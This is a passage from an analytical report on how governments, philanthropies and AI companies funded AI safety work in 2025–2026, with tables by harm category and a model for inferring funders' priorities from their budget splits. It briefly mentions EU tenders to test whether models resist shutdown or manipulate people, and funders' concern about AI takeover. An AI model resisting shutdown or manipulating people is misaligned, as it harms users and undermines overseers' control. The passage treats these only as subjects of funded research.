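The average is about €1.5 million per lot, but the total doesn't show whether the Commission values tests for loss of control more than tests for manipulation. Even the price of a single lot would be an unreliable measure of the Commission's concern. Testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents may require rare specialists and secure premises, while a manipulation study may need only volunteers and a website. The nerve agent tests could therefore cost more even if officials were more worried about manipulation.

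The lots also fit these categories only loosely. Measuring whether a model resists shutdown does not make it obedient, and a manipulation test may find that a model misleads people even when nobody is misusing it. All six lots serve the enforcement of one law, so there is a case for counting the whole €9.08 million as governance. The lots are most useful as evidence of which harms officials thought they needed to be able to test for. These include loss of control as a separate item, alongside risks that people in Brussels would have recognised long before ChatGPT.

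The EU funds research with different aims. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of more than €90 billion across all fields of science, and it funds "trustworthy AI" mainly under a heading that combines digital technology, industry and space. One 2021 call for proposals was for AI with verifiable robustness, low energy use and transparency, and its title included the goal of boosting industrial competitiveness. Another 2021 call covered gender, race and other biases in AI.

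The bias call funds near-term harm mitigation. The robustness call resembles AI Forge, but for factories instead of armed forces. A consortium might use it to show that a machine-vision system will stop a press when a worker's hand is in the way. That prevents harm, and the same mathematics might one day help to verify a much more powerful system, but nothing in the call's purpose or its place in an industrial programme suggests a focus on catastrophe. Counting all of Horizon's "trustworthy AI" projects as AI safety funding would produce a large total made up mostly of other work.

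### Canada

Canada's 2024 budget included C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November. Spread evenly, that is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is less than the American CAISI receives. The same budget set aside another C$50 million to mitigate a near-term harm by retraining workers in industries that AI disrupts. Both amounts were far smaller than the C$2 billion for computing power, which was mainly meant to help Canadian researchers and companies keep up with foreign ones.

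The institute has two research programmes. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs one on the government's own priorities. CIFAR, a research charity that coordinates Canada's national AI strategy, runs the other, which funds independent scientists. Two early projects in CIFAR's programme deal with bias against dialect speakers and the protection of courts from AI-generated evidence. British ministers removed bias from their institute's remit in the year CIFAR launched these projects, and bias is not on CAISI's list.

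Canada also supports research on advanced systems through the UK-led Alignment Project, in which the institute and CIFAR are partners. A small institute may get more from joining such a fund than from running its own, because it can use British reviewers and choose from proposals from around the world.

No statute specifies which harms the Canadian institute must study, which is partly why it can fund both dialect research and alignment. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual, and dealt separately with biased decisions. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Had it passed, Canada's enforcement money would have been spent under a definition of harm centred on individuals, which did not obviously cover the loss of human control.

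### Budgets that follow mandates

A private donor who becomes more afraid of extinction can move money the next day, but a government official usually can't. If the head of NIST concluded that loss of control was the greatest danger, the agency could develop ways to measure it, but Congress would limit CAISI's funding, and NIST would have to defend the spending as part of its work on measurement and standards. It would be very hard to justify founding something like Resolution, with dozens of theorists looking for proofs about superintelligence, on those terms.

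Funding justified by national security tends to go to work on dangers that involve an enemy. CAISI's request mentions chemical and biological threats and models from China, and its recent work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Accidents are harder to justify this way, although they might kill as many people. AI Forge is a partial exception because an army has its own reasons to want agents that stop when told, so a military funder can fund control research without believing that AI might take over the world.

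Industrial policy also influences safety funding. In its case for more than doubling CAISI's budget, NIST starts with American dominance of the AI market and presents safety testing as one way to achieve it, since foreign customers may prefer models that a government laboratory has examined. This argument can win votes from legislators who dismiss warnings of catastrophe, but it also makes the funding vulnerable if a test result threatens sales.

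The AI Safety Institute became CAISI under a new administration, and the change followed that administration's view of regulation. The announcement does not suggest that researchers had found discrimination to be less harmful, or cyberattacks more harmful, than previously thought. Europe's range of concerns also owes much to the EU's legal tradition, in which product laws must protect fundamental rights. A large European share of funding for work on bias, or a small American one, is therefore weak evidence of how severe officials in either place expect AI's harms to become.

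## The funders compared, category by category

The funders report their money over different periods and in different currencies, so the figures in this section are converted to US dollars a year. Humanity AI's $500 million over five years becomes $100 million a year, and Canada's C$50 million over five years becomes about US$7 million a year. British budgets run from April to March and are converted at about $1.34 to the pound. The European tender has no stated period, so all of it is counted in 2025.

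Coefficient Giving doesn't publish the length of every grant, so its total can't be converted to an annual figure this way. Three of its large 2026 grants, to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Kairos, total $188 million in commitments, or about $83 million a year. If all its grants lasted two years, Coefficient would pay out roughly $675 million for AI work in 2026, made up of half of this year's $1 billion and half of last year's $351 million. The table uses the full commitments, which makes Coefficient look larger beside Humanity AI than it would on an annual basis.

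Some of the category figures also rest on assumptions:

- Coefficient's $157 million for technical research in 2025 counts as superhuman-alignment research, though some of it also helps against misuse. The rest of that year's AI total counts as fieldbuilding, including an unknown amount for security.
- The 2026 split applies the 2025 proportions, about 45% to 55%, to the expected $1 billion. Among Coefficient's five large announced grants, alignment's share was higher, at 64%.
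- All of Coefficient's biosecurity money counts as resilience.
- The AI Security Institute's grants count in the year the money was announced, and the table subtracts them from the institute's budget. Partners paid for part of them, so the remainder is slightly too low.
- CAISI's whole allowance counts as misuse safeguards, because most of its listed tests concern weapons and cyberattacks.

The last row combines the ten other funders in Manifund's bulletin: Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, Lightcone Commons, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund, and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

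Amounts are in millions of dollars. P means a pledge, C a commitment and E an estimate. A blank means the data don't support a number, which is different from zero.

| Funder | Year | Superhuman-alignment research | Misuse safeguards | Resilience | Near-term harm mitigation | Fieldbuilding | Governance | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | 157 E | | 65 C | | 194 E | | |
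| | 2026 | 450 E | | 150 C | | 550 E | | |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 4 E | 2 E | under 0.1 C | 1 E | 4 E | 11 E | 12 C |
| | 2026 | | | | | | | 63 C |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | | | | | | | 130 P |
| Humanity AI | 2026 | | | | 2.5 C | 8 C | 6.5 C | 82 P |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | 23 E | 2 E | 2 E | | | | 62 C |
| | 2026 | 16 E | | | | | | 64 C |
| CAISI (United States) | 2026 | | 10 E | | | | | |
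| EU AI Office tender | 2025 | | | | | | | 10 P |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2025 | | | | | | | 7 C |
| | 2026 | | | | | | | 7 C |
| Ten other funders | 2025 | | | | | | | 122 E |
| | 2026 | | | | | | | 538 E |
| **Total** | **2025** | **184** | **4** | **67** | **1** | **198** | **11** | **213** |
| | **2026** | **466** | **10** | **150** | **2.5** | **558** | **6.5** | **884** |

No cell is marked as a disbursement, because none of these funders publishes its payments by purpose.

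Unsorted funding is the largest category in 2026, at 43% of about $2.1 billion, up from 31% of about $680 million in 2025. Most of the newer funders are among those that publish least, so the record has become less informative as funding has grown.

Nearly three-quarters of the money that can be assigned to one of the four harm-reduction categories goes to alignment research in both years. Resilience gets about a quarter, while misuse safeguards and near-term harms get almost nothing. But Coefficient supplies 85% of the alignment money in 2025 and 97% in 2026, so these proportions mostly reflect one funder's grants.

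The figures in the governance column are certainly too low. Coefficient has a policy team in Washington whose budget it doesn't publish, and Astralis funds a good deal of governance work that is included in the last row but not shown separately. The near-term column also omits foundations outside the Humanity AI coalition, such as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

Even the estimates of funders' total giving are rough. Manifund's bulletin projects that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund will give $40 million in 2026, while its Trace database lists $25 million. Regranting also causes some money to be counted twice, though BlueDot's expected $11 million is too little to change the ranking of the columns.

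### Four tests of the ranking

Each cell below gives the 2025 figure and then the 2026 figure, in millions of dollars.

| Test | Superhuman-alignment research | Misuse safeguards | Resilience | Near-term harm mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sorted above | 184 / 466 | 4 / 10 | 67 / 150 | 1 / 2.5 |
| Coefficient's biosecurity money moved to misuse | 184 / 466 | 69 / 160 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 2.5 |
| Fieldbuilding spread evenly | 234 / 606 | 54 / 150 | 117 / 290 | 51 / 142 |
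| Disbursements only | no figures | no figures | no figures | no figures |
| Coefficient left out | 27 / 16 | 4 / 10 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 2.5 |

**Biosecurity.** Resilience and misuse swap second and third place depending on which category includes Coefficient's biosecurity money. Most of Coefficient's plan is for respirators, cleaner buildings, detection and medicines, so resilience is the better label. But someone who thinks of biosecurity mainly as stopping terrorists from making a pathogen would count the same grants as misuse funding, and conclude that funders neglect resilience and take misuse seriously. Anyone claiming that one of the two is short of money needs to say where they counted the biosecurity budget.

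**Fieldbuilding.** Spreading fieldbuilding money evenly across the categories favours near-term harms, since Coefficient's training grants mostly prepare people for careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Alignment research still comes first. Resilience would match it in 2025 only if about 80% of the fieldbuilding money went to resilience and the rest to alignment, which seems unlikely given programmes like Kairos's. A bigger uncertainty is how much of Coefficient's fieldbuilding figure is security work. If half of the $194 million paid for keeping models out of criminals' hands, misuse safeguards would have received about $100 million in 2025, more than resilience.

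**Disbursements.** Counting only money already paid out excludes nearly all of the funding. The OpenAI Foundation had paid out almost $200 million by late September, but that covers all its programmes, including medical research. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 round, recipients had received only about $6 million of the $34 million. Most committed money probably arrives eventually, but promises are less reliable. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised and the announcement has disappeared from the fund's website. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, granted about $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to give money back.

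Without Coefficient, alignment research keeps a narrow lead, but the lead means very little because only $28.5 million of the 2026 money can be assigned to any of the four categories, against $884 million that can't. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million alone could put any category first. If Humanity AI spent all of its remaining $82 million on near-term harms, that category would move from third place to first.

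Alignment research's lead over the other three categories therefore depends on counting commitments and including Coefficient. The lead holds under the biosecurity test and when fieldbuilding money is spread evenly, but it would disappear if more than about four-fifths of that money belonged under resilience. Second place is much less secure, because relabelling alone can change it. The sharp rise in giving from 2025 to 2026 holds under three of the tests. Without Coefficient, the total still grows about 3.5-fold, from $262 million to $927 million, though missing 2025 figures for Astralis and GTR exaggerate this growth somewhat. Confirming the rise on the remaining test would require payment records.

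The only conclusion that holds under all four tests is that the published record is too incomplete to rank the categories across the whole field. In both years, at least 30% of the money can't be sorted under any of the tests, and without Coefficient the unsorted share in 2026 is 95%.

### Public money under other names

Backing up a hospital's records protects it against an AI-assisted attack, whether or not the backup is labelled AI safety. Most of the money for this kind of protection comes from ordinary public budgets. Britain's October 2026 package alone includes £295 million (about $396 million) for biosecurity and cyberdefence, more than two and a half times the total in the table's resilience column for that year. The government gave no period for most of this money, but spread over four years it would still add about $99 million a year.

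The United States has a similar imbalance inside a single agency. The proposed 5% cut to NIST's cybersecurity and privacy work is $4.5 million, which implies a budget of about $90 million a year. That is nine times the maximum CAISI could receive in 2026. NIST accounts for a small part of the total, since the federal government spends billions of dollars a year on computer security and on preparing for epidemics.

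This can reverse which field looks more neglected. Going by the table, a $10 million gift would add about 7% to resilience funding in 2026 and about 2% to alignment funding, so resilience looks more than three times as neglected. But if governments already spend $10 billion a year on relevant defences, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same gift would add about 0.1% to resilience funding, and alignment would look about 20 times as neglected as resilience.

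The second comparison can also be misleading. A government may spend heavily on influenza vaccines and nothing on respirators that would work against an unknown pathogen, so another $10 million for respirators could still do a great deal even though the field as a whole is well funded. The donor needs to know whether anyone is already paying for the particular thing the grant would buy.

Of all the categories, near-term harm mitigation has the most support from existing public services. Labour ministries retrain people who lose their jobs, courts hear discrimination cases, and schools employ counsellors. None of these institutions was set up for AI, and some will handle its harms badly, but a child hurt by a chatbot or a clerk replaced by one can at least turn to them. Superhuman-alignment research has no comparable older public budget, so whether it is neglected depends mainly on how much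 AI companies spend on it.

### What the companies spend

In a rare published measurement, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how a laboratory divides its computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

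*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You for Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That includes serving customers. The research share isn't known exactly, so the table below gives rough dollar figures for three possible shares.

| Share of computing used for research and development | Safety computing, at an annual rate |
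|---|---|
| 25% | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $1.2 billion |
| 75% | $1.8 billion |

Even the lowest figure exceeds the $466 million in the table's alignment column for 2026. If the research share were about 42%, one company's safety computing would cost as much as everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

This estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from one week to a year and assumes that safety computing costs the company's average rate. "Safety work" may also include protection against misuse, which belongs in another column. However, the 6% figure could make the effort look too small. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort. The estimate also excludes salaries.

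Safety spending looks smaller when estimated from headcount. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and compared spending on safety roles to a rounding error. If the flight has 300 seats and each person costs $600,000 a year, the staff cost $180 million a year, less than a third of the lowest computing estimate for Anthropic alone. Both the headcount and computing estimates could be right, because a few researchers can use an enormous amount of computing, particularly if AI agents run many of the experiments.

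Companies also give some resources to outside researchers. Manifund lists an October 2026 commitment by the chipmaker Nvidia to provide computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the UK-led Alignment Project's entire fund of about $36 million, though researchers can't use it to pay salaries. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, began in 2023 with just over $10 million and now appears to be winding down.

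How a company divides its computing power may matter more than any grant. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its computing power among capabilities research, safety research, and paying customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. In the model's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

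Those starting probabilities are assumptions, and the benefit depends on how fast safety research turns computing into knowledge, which nobody has measured well. If the model is roughly right, a donor might do more by persuading a company to change its allocation than by paying for the same research outside the company. That would be a reason to fund governance, one of the columns with the poorest records.

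### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Their combined total of roughly $80 million was most of the philanthropic money for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Coefficient Giving committed more than four times that total in August 2026.

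| Funder | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | $63 million recommended |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4 million | closed; successor expected to give $4 million |

Coefficient's figure has grown about 22-fold. Part of that may come from a change in scope, since the 2023 figure counts public grants, while the 2026 figure is the funder's own total and includes security and fieldbuilding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest funder in 2023, has doubled its giving but dropped to sixth on Manifund's list. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis are now ahead of it. Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of the $2.8 billion that *Announcing Trace* reported for all the years from 2003 to August 2026.

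Small grants have grown much less than large ones. Before 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund typically made 100 to 200 grants a year, with a median of about $25,000, but it made only 20 in 2025. BlueDot has since taken over much of this small-grant funding, making 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000 by November 1, 2026. Among large grants, Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than three times the total Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

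The balance between catastrophic and present harms has probably shifted too, though the 2023 estimates left out work on discrimination and jobs. In November 2023, ten philanthropies announced $200 million for present harms, two and a half times what the three main funders gave to catastrophe-focused work that year. The $200 million was a promise of future money, so the comparison overstates present-harm funding. Three years later, Humanity AI's pledge of $100 million a year is a tenth of Coefficient's expected commitments. Catastrophe-focused funding has grown much faster than funding for present harms, which has also continued to grow.

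Government money was new in 2023. Britain announced its £100 million taskforce that April, and the National Science Foundation planned $10 million a year for two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Both countries now have permanent testing bodies, but their budgets have grown far more slowly than those of private funders. The British institute's 2025/26 budget of £66 million was larger than Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2023, but about a quarter of Coefficient's in 2025.

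Company safety teams were small. A rough estimate for 2023 is that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture had 25 to 95 safety staff in total, costing about $32 million a year. The 300 people on Olson's imagined flight would be several times as many. The 2023 estimate excludes most spending on computing, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

The industry has grown faster than any of the outside money. Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million in 2023, by You's figures, and Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year equalled about 11% of it. By the third quarter of 2026, the annualized bill was about 90 times as large, and Coefficient's $1 billion equals about 2.5% of it. An outside laboratory that wants to test ideas on models as large as the companies' own is therefore less able to afford it than in 2023, even with 22 times as much money from its main funder.

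## What the splits reveal about beliefs on severity

A funder may spend most of its money on alignment research and still value resilience more, because it also has to consider what others already fund. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

### A model of the best split

Suppose a funder gives category i a value of w_i, which is the probability of the harm, times its size, times how far money can reduce it. The funder spends x_i on the category and everyone else spends y_i. The good done is then

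w_i · ln(x_i + y_i)

The logarithm (ln) makes returns diminish. Each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good, so going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

An extra dollar in the category adds w_i / (x_i + y_i). If this figure were higher for alignment than for resilience, the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from resilience to alignment. At the best split, the figure must therefore be equal across all the categories the funder pays for. If λ is that shared figure, then

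x_i + y_i = w_i / λ

Total spending on each of these categories, from all sources, is therefore proportional to w_i.

For example, suppose others spend $20 million on alignment and $380 million on resilience, and a funder with $100 million gives $80 million to alignment and $20 million to resilience. Total spending is then $100 million on alignment and $400 million on resilience. If the funder considers this the best split, it values resilience four times as highly as alignment, even though it gives alignment 80% of its own money.

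When a funder gives a category nothing, the model provides only an upper bound on w_i. If the same funder gave all $100 million to alignment, the totals would be $120 million for alignment and $380 million for resilience. The first dollar for resilience would add w_i / 380, and the funder must think this is no more than the last dollar for alignment adds. The funder's w_i for resilience could then be anything from zero to about 3.2 times its w_i for alignment (380 divided by 120).

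### How far the assumptions matter

The logarithm has some theoretical support. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between a problem's difficulty and the benefit of solving it. If the field has about as many $1 million problems as $100,000 problems, solving all the harder ones costs ten times as much for roughly the same benefit, so returns are roughly logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes cases where one discovery matters far more than the next. Alignment research is a young field, and a proof of the kind Resolution hopes for might be such a discovery.

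Returns may also diminish more or less steeply than under the logarithm. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was running it at the time, guessed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much in causes such as AI risk, once annual giving had reached tens of millions of dollars. One curve that fits this guess is w_i times total spending to the power 0.3.

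The table applies different assumptions to the same gift of $80 million to alignment and $20 million to resilience. The totals are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Alignment total | Resilience total | Value of resilience relative to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Karnofsky's guess replaces the logarithm | 100 | 400 | 2.6 |
| Governments spend another $3.6 billion on resilience | 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
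| AI companies spend another $600 million on alignment | 700 | 400 | 0.6 |
| The funder ignores other people's money | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

The implied value of resilience varies by a factor of 160, even though the grants are identical. It depends much less on the shape of the curve than on what counts as other people's spending. Counting the $600 million, the lowest of the earlier estimates of what Anthropic alone spends on computing for safety work, is enough to reverse the ranking. An outsider would also need to know what the funder believed others were spending when it made the grants, and funders rarely publish that.

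More strangely, the model implies that two funders have the same relative values if they see the same totals and both give something to alignment and to resilience. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both did so in 2025, when the totals that could be sorted were about $184 million for alignment and $67 million for resilience. The model therefore implies that both valued alignment 2.7 times as highly as resilience, even though Coefficient gave about $2.40 to alignment for every dollar to resilience and SFF gave more than $100.

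A likely reason is that the categories aren't uniform. Respirators and research on feeding people after a disaster both count as resilience, but more money for one does little to reduce the need for the other. The funders may also disagree and not follow the model. The model is better at showing how far a budget share can be from a funder's values than at measuring those values.

### Why the value of a category is not its severity

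Even if an outsider could work out w_i exactly, its value would not show how bad a funder expects AI to get. Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that kills one million. The expected deaths are 80 million from the first and 200,000 from the second, a ratio of 400 to 1.

That ratio could be offset if the same money would prevent a much larger share of the smaller harm. If $100 million would prevent either 40% of the expected deaths from the smaller disaster or 0.1% of those from extinction, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation either way. Counting future people raises the ratio from 400 to about 40,000 if extinction would also prevent the births of a hundred people for everyone now alive and the funder gives them full weight.

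The figure of 80 million expected deaths is ambiguous too. It could represent a 10% chance of 800 million deaths, which would leave most people alive, or a 1% chance of eight billion.

Economists have run into a similar problem with welfare programmes. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. It gave indigenous households higher priority, which could mean that the programme put more weight on their welfare or that they gained more from the money. To find out, the economists estimated how much each kind of household gained, then calculated what weights on different households' welfare would best explain the programme's ranking.

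On the study's logarithmic scale, being indigenous raised a household's priority by 0.61. This apparent favouritism came from the larger gains to indigenous households. Once the economists allowed for those gains, the implied weight on indigenous households was −0.17, slightly below that on others.

PROGRESA had data that AI safety lacks. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 were randomly chosen to join in 1998 and the other 186 had to wait until 2000, so researchers could compare families with and without the money. No similar trial can test whether alignment research prevents a catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe. Trials are possible for some mid-scale harms. For example, a health agency could put air filters in randomly chosen schools and compare infections. This kind of audit is therefore most feasible for the harms that catastrophe-focused funders pay least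 to prevent.

Björkegren and colleagues also caution that the implied values will be wrong if policymakers had different beliefs about a programme's effects. A funder who wrongly thought alignment was easy might fund it heavily, and an auditor who knew how hard it was could mistake this optimism for an intense fear of extinction.

Researchers can also ask people directly what they value. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) describes a survey of 429 Mexican residents about which households should get help and which benefits mattered most. Their values mostly matched the programme's, except that the residents favoured indigenous households and the programme did not. AI safety funders could answer similar questions, such as how large a cut in the risk of a million deaths they would value as much as a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction.

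### What rejected grants would add

Choices reveal more when the rejected options are public. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* inferred a state highways division's decision rule from the freeway routes it chose, and tested whether politics had influenced those choices. Anyone can estimate what a rejected route on a map would have cost, but most rejected grant proposals stay private.

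Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows how rejected grants could limit the range of values a funder might place on one cause relative to another. Sempere calls units of good done in one cause "greens" and in the other "reds". If a funder pays for 10 greens when the same money would have bought 2 reds, it must value a green at 0.2 reds or more. If it also pays for 3 reds instead of 5 greens, it must value a green at 0.6 reds or less.

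The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to publishing the necessary data, because it lists grants that evaluators recommended beyond those Jaan Tallinn funded. These grants narrowly missed his funding, and other donors might take them up. An outsider would still have to estimate how much good each one would do.

### Two views of severity, one budget

Funders with opposite views of severity can choose the same budget. In the example where others spend $20 million on alignment and $380 million on resilience, a funder with the bimodal view might place no value on resilience. A second funder might expect disasters of every size and value resilience three times as highly as alignment. Each would give its whole $100 million to alignment, the second because others already spend so much on resilience.

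Funders with opposite views on severity might also both buy respirators, one to prepare for an AI-designed pathogen that threatens to kill everyone and the other to prepare for pandemics of any size.

A funder's reasons for rejecting proposals are therefore better evidence of its beliefs about severity than its spending totals. If both respirator buyers received a proposal to protect hospitals from ransomware, the one with the bimodal view would have little reason to fund it. The other might also reject it because it considers hospital security the health service's job, so a rejection alone would be weak evidence of the bimodal view.

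### Dividing money across moral views

The model assumes that a funder can compare all its causes on one scale. Coefficient doesn't try to do this for its whole budget. It practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several sets of beliefs about what matters and how to do good.

Karnofsky made the original case for spreading money across worldviews in 2016, partly based on diminishing returns. Suppose ten worldviews each get an equal share of the money. Nine produce one unit of good each and the best produces five, for a total of 14. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best one would produce 10. Spreading loses its advantage when one worldview is far better than the rest. If the best produced 100 units from its share, concentrating the money would produce 200 units and spreading it would produce 109.

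Karnofsky also argued from fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they would probably agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. A third reason was that a funder that keeps staff in several fields can change direction if its beliefs change.

Coefficient Giving's current account of its policy, *Worldview Diversification*, describes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient thinks there may be no common scale for comparing them, though it calls this position controversial. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximise its impact by any single standard. Open Philanthropy once expected to recommend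 that causes focused on the long-term future get at least half of its available capital.

Coefficient's spending on AI and malaria reveals more about how much it trusts the worldview behind each than about how severe it thinks each problem is. Its split between AI and biosecurity is better evidence of its beliefs about severity, because both are catastrophic risks and staff can compare them by the same standard.

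Sempere objects that fixed budgets for each cause lead to inconsistent choices. In the earlier example, the funder pays for 3 reds in the first year and turns down 5 greens. In the second year good green projects are scarce, but the green budget hasn't changed, so the funder pays for 4 greens and turns down 4 reds. If it had made the opposite choice both years, it would have funded 4 reds and 5 greens instead of 3 reds and 4 greens, a gain of one each.

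This objection works even if greens and reds have no common scale, because the funder does better on both. It is harder to apply in practice, because the funder would have to predict in the first year what it could buy in the second, and Sempere concedes that estimates of the value of work on the long-term future are very rudimentary.

Dividing money according to credibility could also be a sensible response to uncertainty. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* simulates several rules for a funder unsure how valuable its causes are. On average, funding each cause in proportion to the best guess of its value came closest to the ideal allocation. A funder that applied this rule to its own money alone would be in the last row of the table above, where giving 80% to alignment does mean valuing it four times as highly.

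### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's AI grants fit its stated concern with catastrophe well. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* page says the fund aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, and technical research and fieldbuilding account for most of the fund's known spending. George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for catastrophic risks, wrote in *A personal letter on transformative AI* in April 2026 that the team focuses mostly on risks that could kill billions of people or be similarly bad. He mentions mass job loss and political instability as "less doomsday things to worry about". Coefficient's call for work on the economic effects of AI is capped at about 3% of this year's expected AI safety commitments.

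The people who lead the largest budget for catastrophic AI harms do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Rosenfeld thinks people are more likely than not to avoid the worst outcomes. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient first took up AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

There is also some evidence that spending does not match beliefs about severity. Rosenfeld thinks these risks are probably greater than any other problem, but about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient is on track to give in 2026 will go to other causes. Rosenfeld's three main concerns are misuse, AI takeover and extreme concentration of power, such as a coup by the head of an AI company. None of the five large grants announced this year focuses mainly on concentration of power, though Coefficient may fund work on it through its policy team, whose budget is not public.

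Half the money goes elsewhere because of worldview diversification and, in part, donors' wishes. In March 2025, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation's grants were less close than before to what its leaders would recommend without constraints. Other donors supplied about 15% of the 2024 funding, and many wanted their money to go to particular causes.

Changes in spending over time are no easier to interpret. Berger conceded that technical AI safety spending had been too slow in 2024, and blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. The spending then more than tripled in 2025. Coefficient Giving attributes this partly to better AI systems, which had made safety experiments more useful. In the model, this raises w_i without changing the probability or size of the harm, so a larger budget does not necessarily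 mean that the funder has become more worried.

Growth in spending on other causes also makes rising AI safety budgets weaker evidence of growing alarm about AI. Coefficient Giving directed $87 million to the charities GiveWell recommends in 2024. It had committed $175 million for 2026, then raised that to $1 billion, citing the money it expects from future donors. That is more than 11 times the 2024 amount, while AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold. This difference doesn't show that Coefficient's concern about malaria has grown faster than its concern about AI.

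Staff time is another constraint, and in September Coefficient Giving called it the main one. The model can include it as an added cost for each dollar granted. If staff time doubles the effective cost of grants to new organisations, the best total for them is half what w_i alone would suggest.

A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* questioned this explanation, naming five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The commenter also said that SFF's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars in a month or two. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some good groups want money from other donors, that some extra spending would do good but fall below Coefficient's bar, and that other groups were waiting for staff to review them. Only the second of these reasons is a judgement about the value of the spending.

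In his 2026 letter, Berger says Coefficient Giving has tried in the past to equalise marginal returns, which is the model's central condition. Coefficient now wants to focus more on large goals, because many of its best grants went to organisations it first had to help create. Those grants were far better than its marginal ones, so the model will probably describe Coefficient less accurately as this work grows.

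### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF warns of human extinction in its announcements, and about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI. Its neglect of resilience and its heavy support for policy work and a campaign to halt superintelligence make sense for someone who doubts that alignment research will succeed in time. Tallinn's other activities are consistent with these views. Hsu reports in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* that Tallinn co-founded two research and advocacy organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

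Hsu also describes Tallinn as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. These investments seem to conflict with those fears, but a worried investor might want influence over a company's safety decisions, and the returns can pay for grants. Investments are therefore even harder to interpret than donations.

Another apparent mismatch is that only about $4 million of the 2025 round went to technical alignment research, compared with at least $11 million for policy. Other funders' spending could account for this. Under the model, the sorted 2025 totals of $184 million for alignment and $11 million for governance would imply that SFF values alignment about 17 times as highly as governance. This ratio is almost certainly wrong, since the governance total leaves out Coefficient's policy grants. If those grants came to $100 million, the ratio would be about 1.7.

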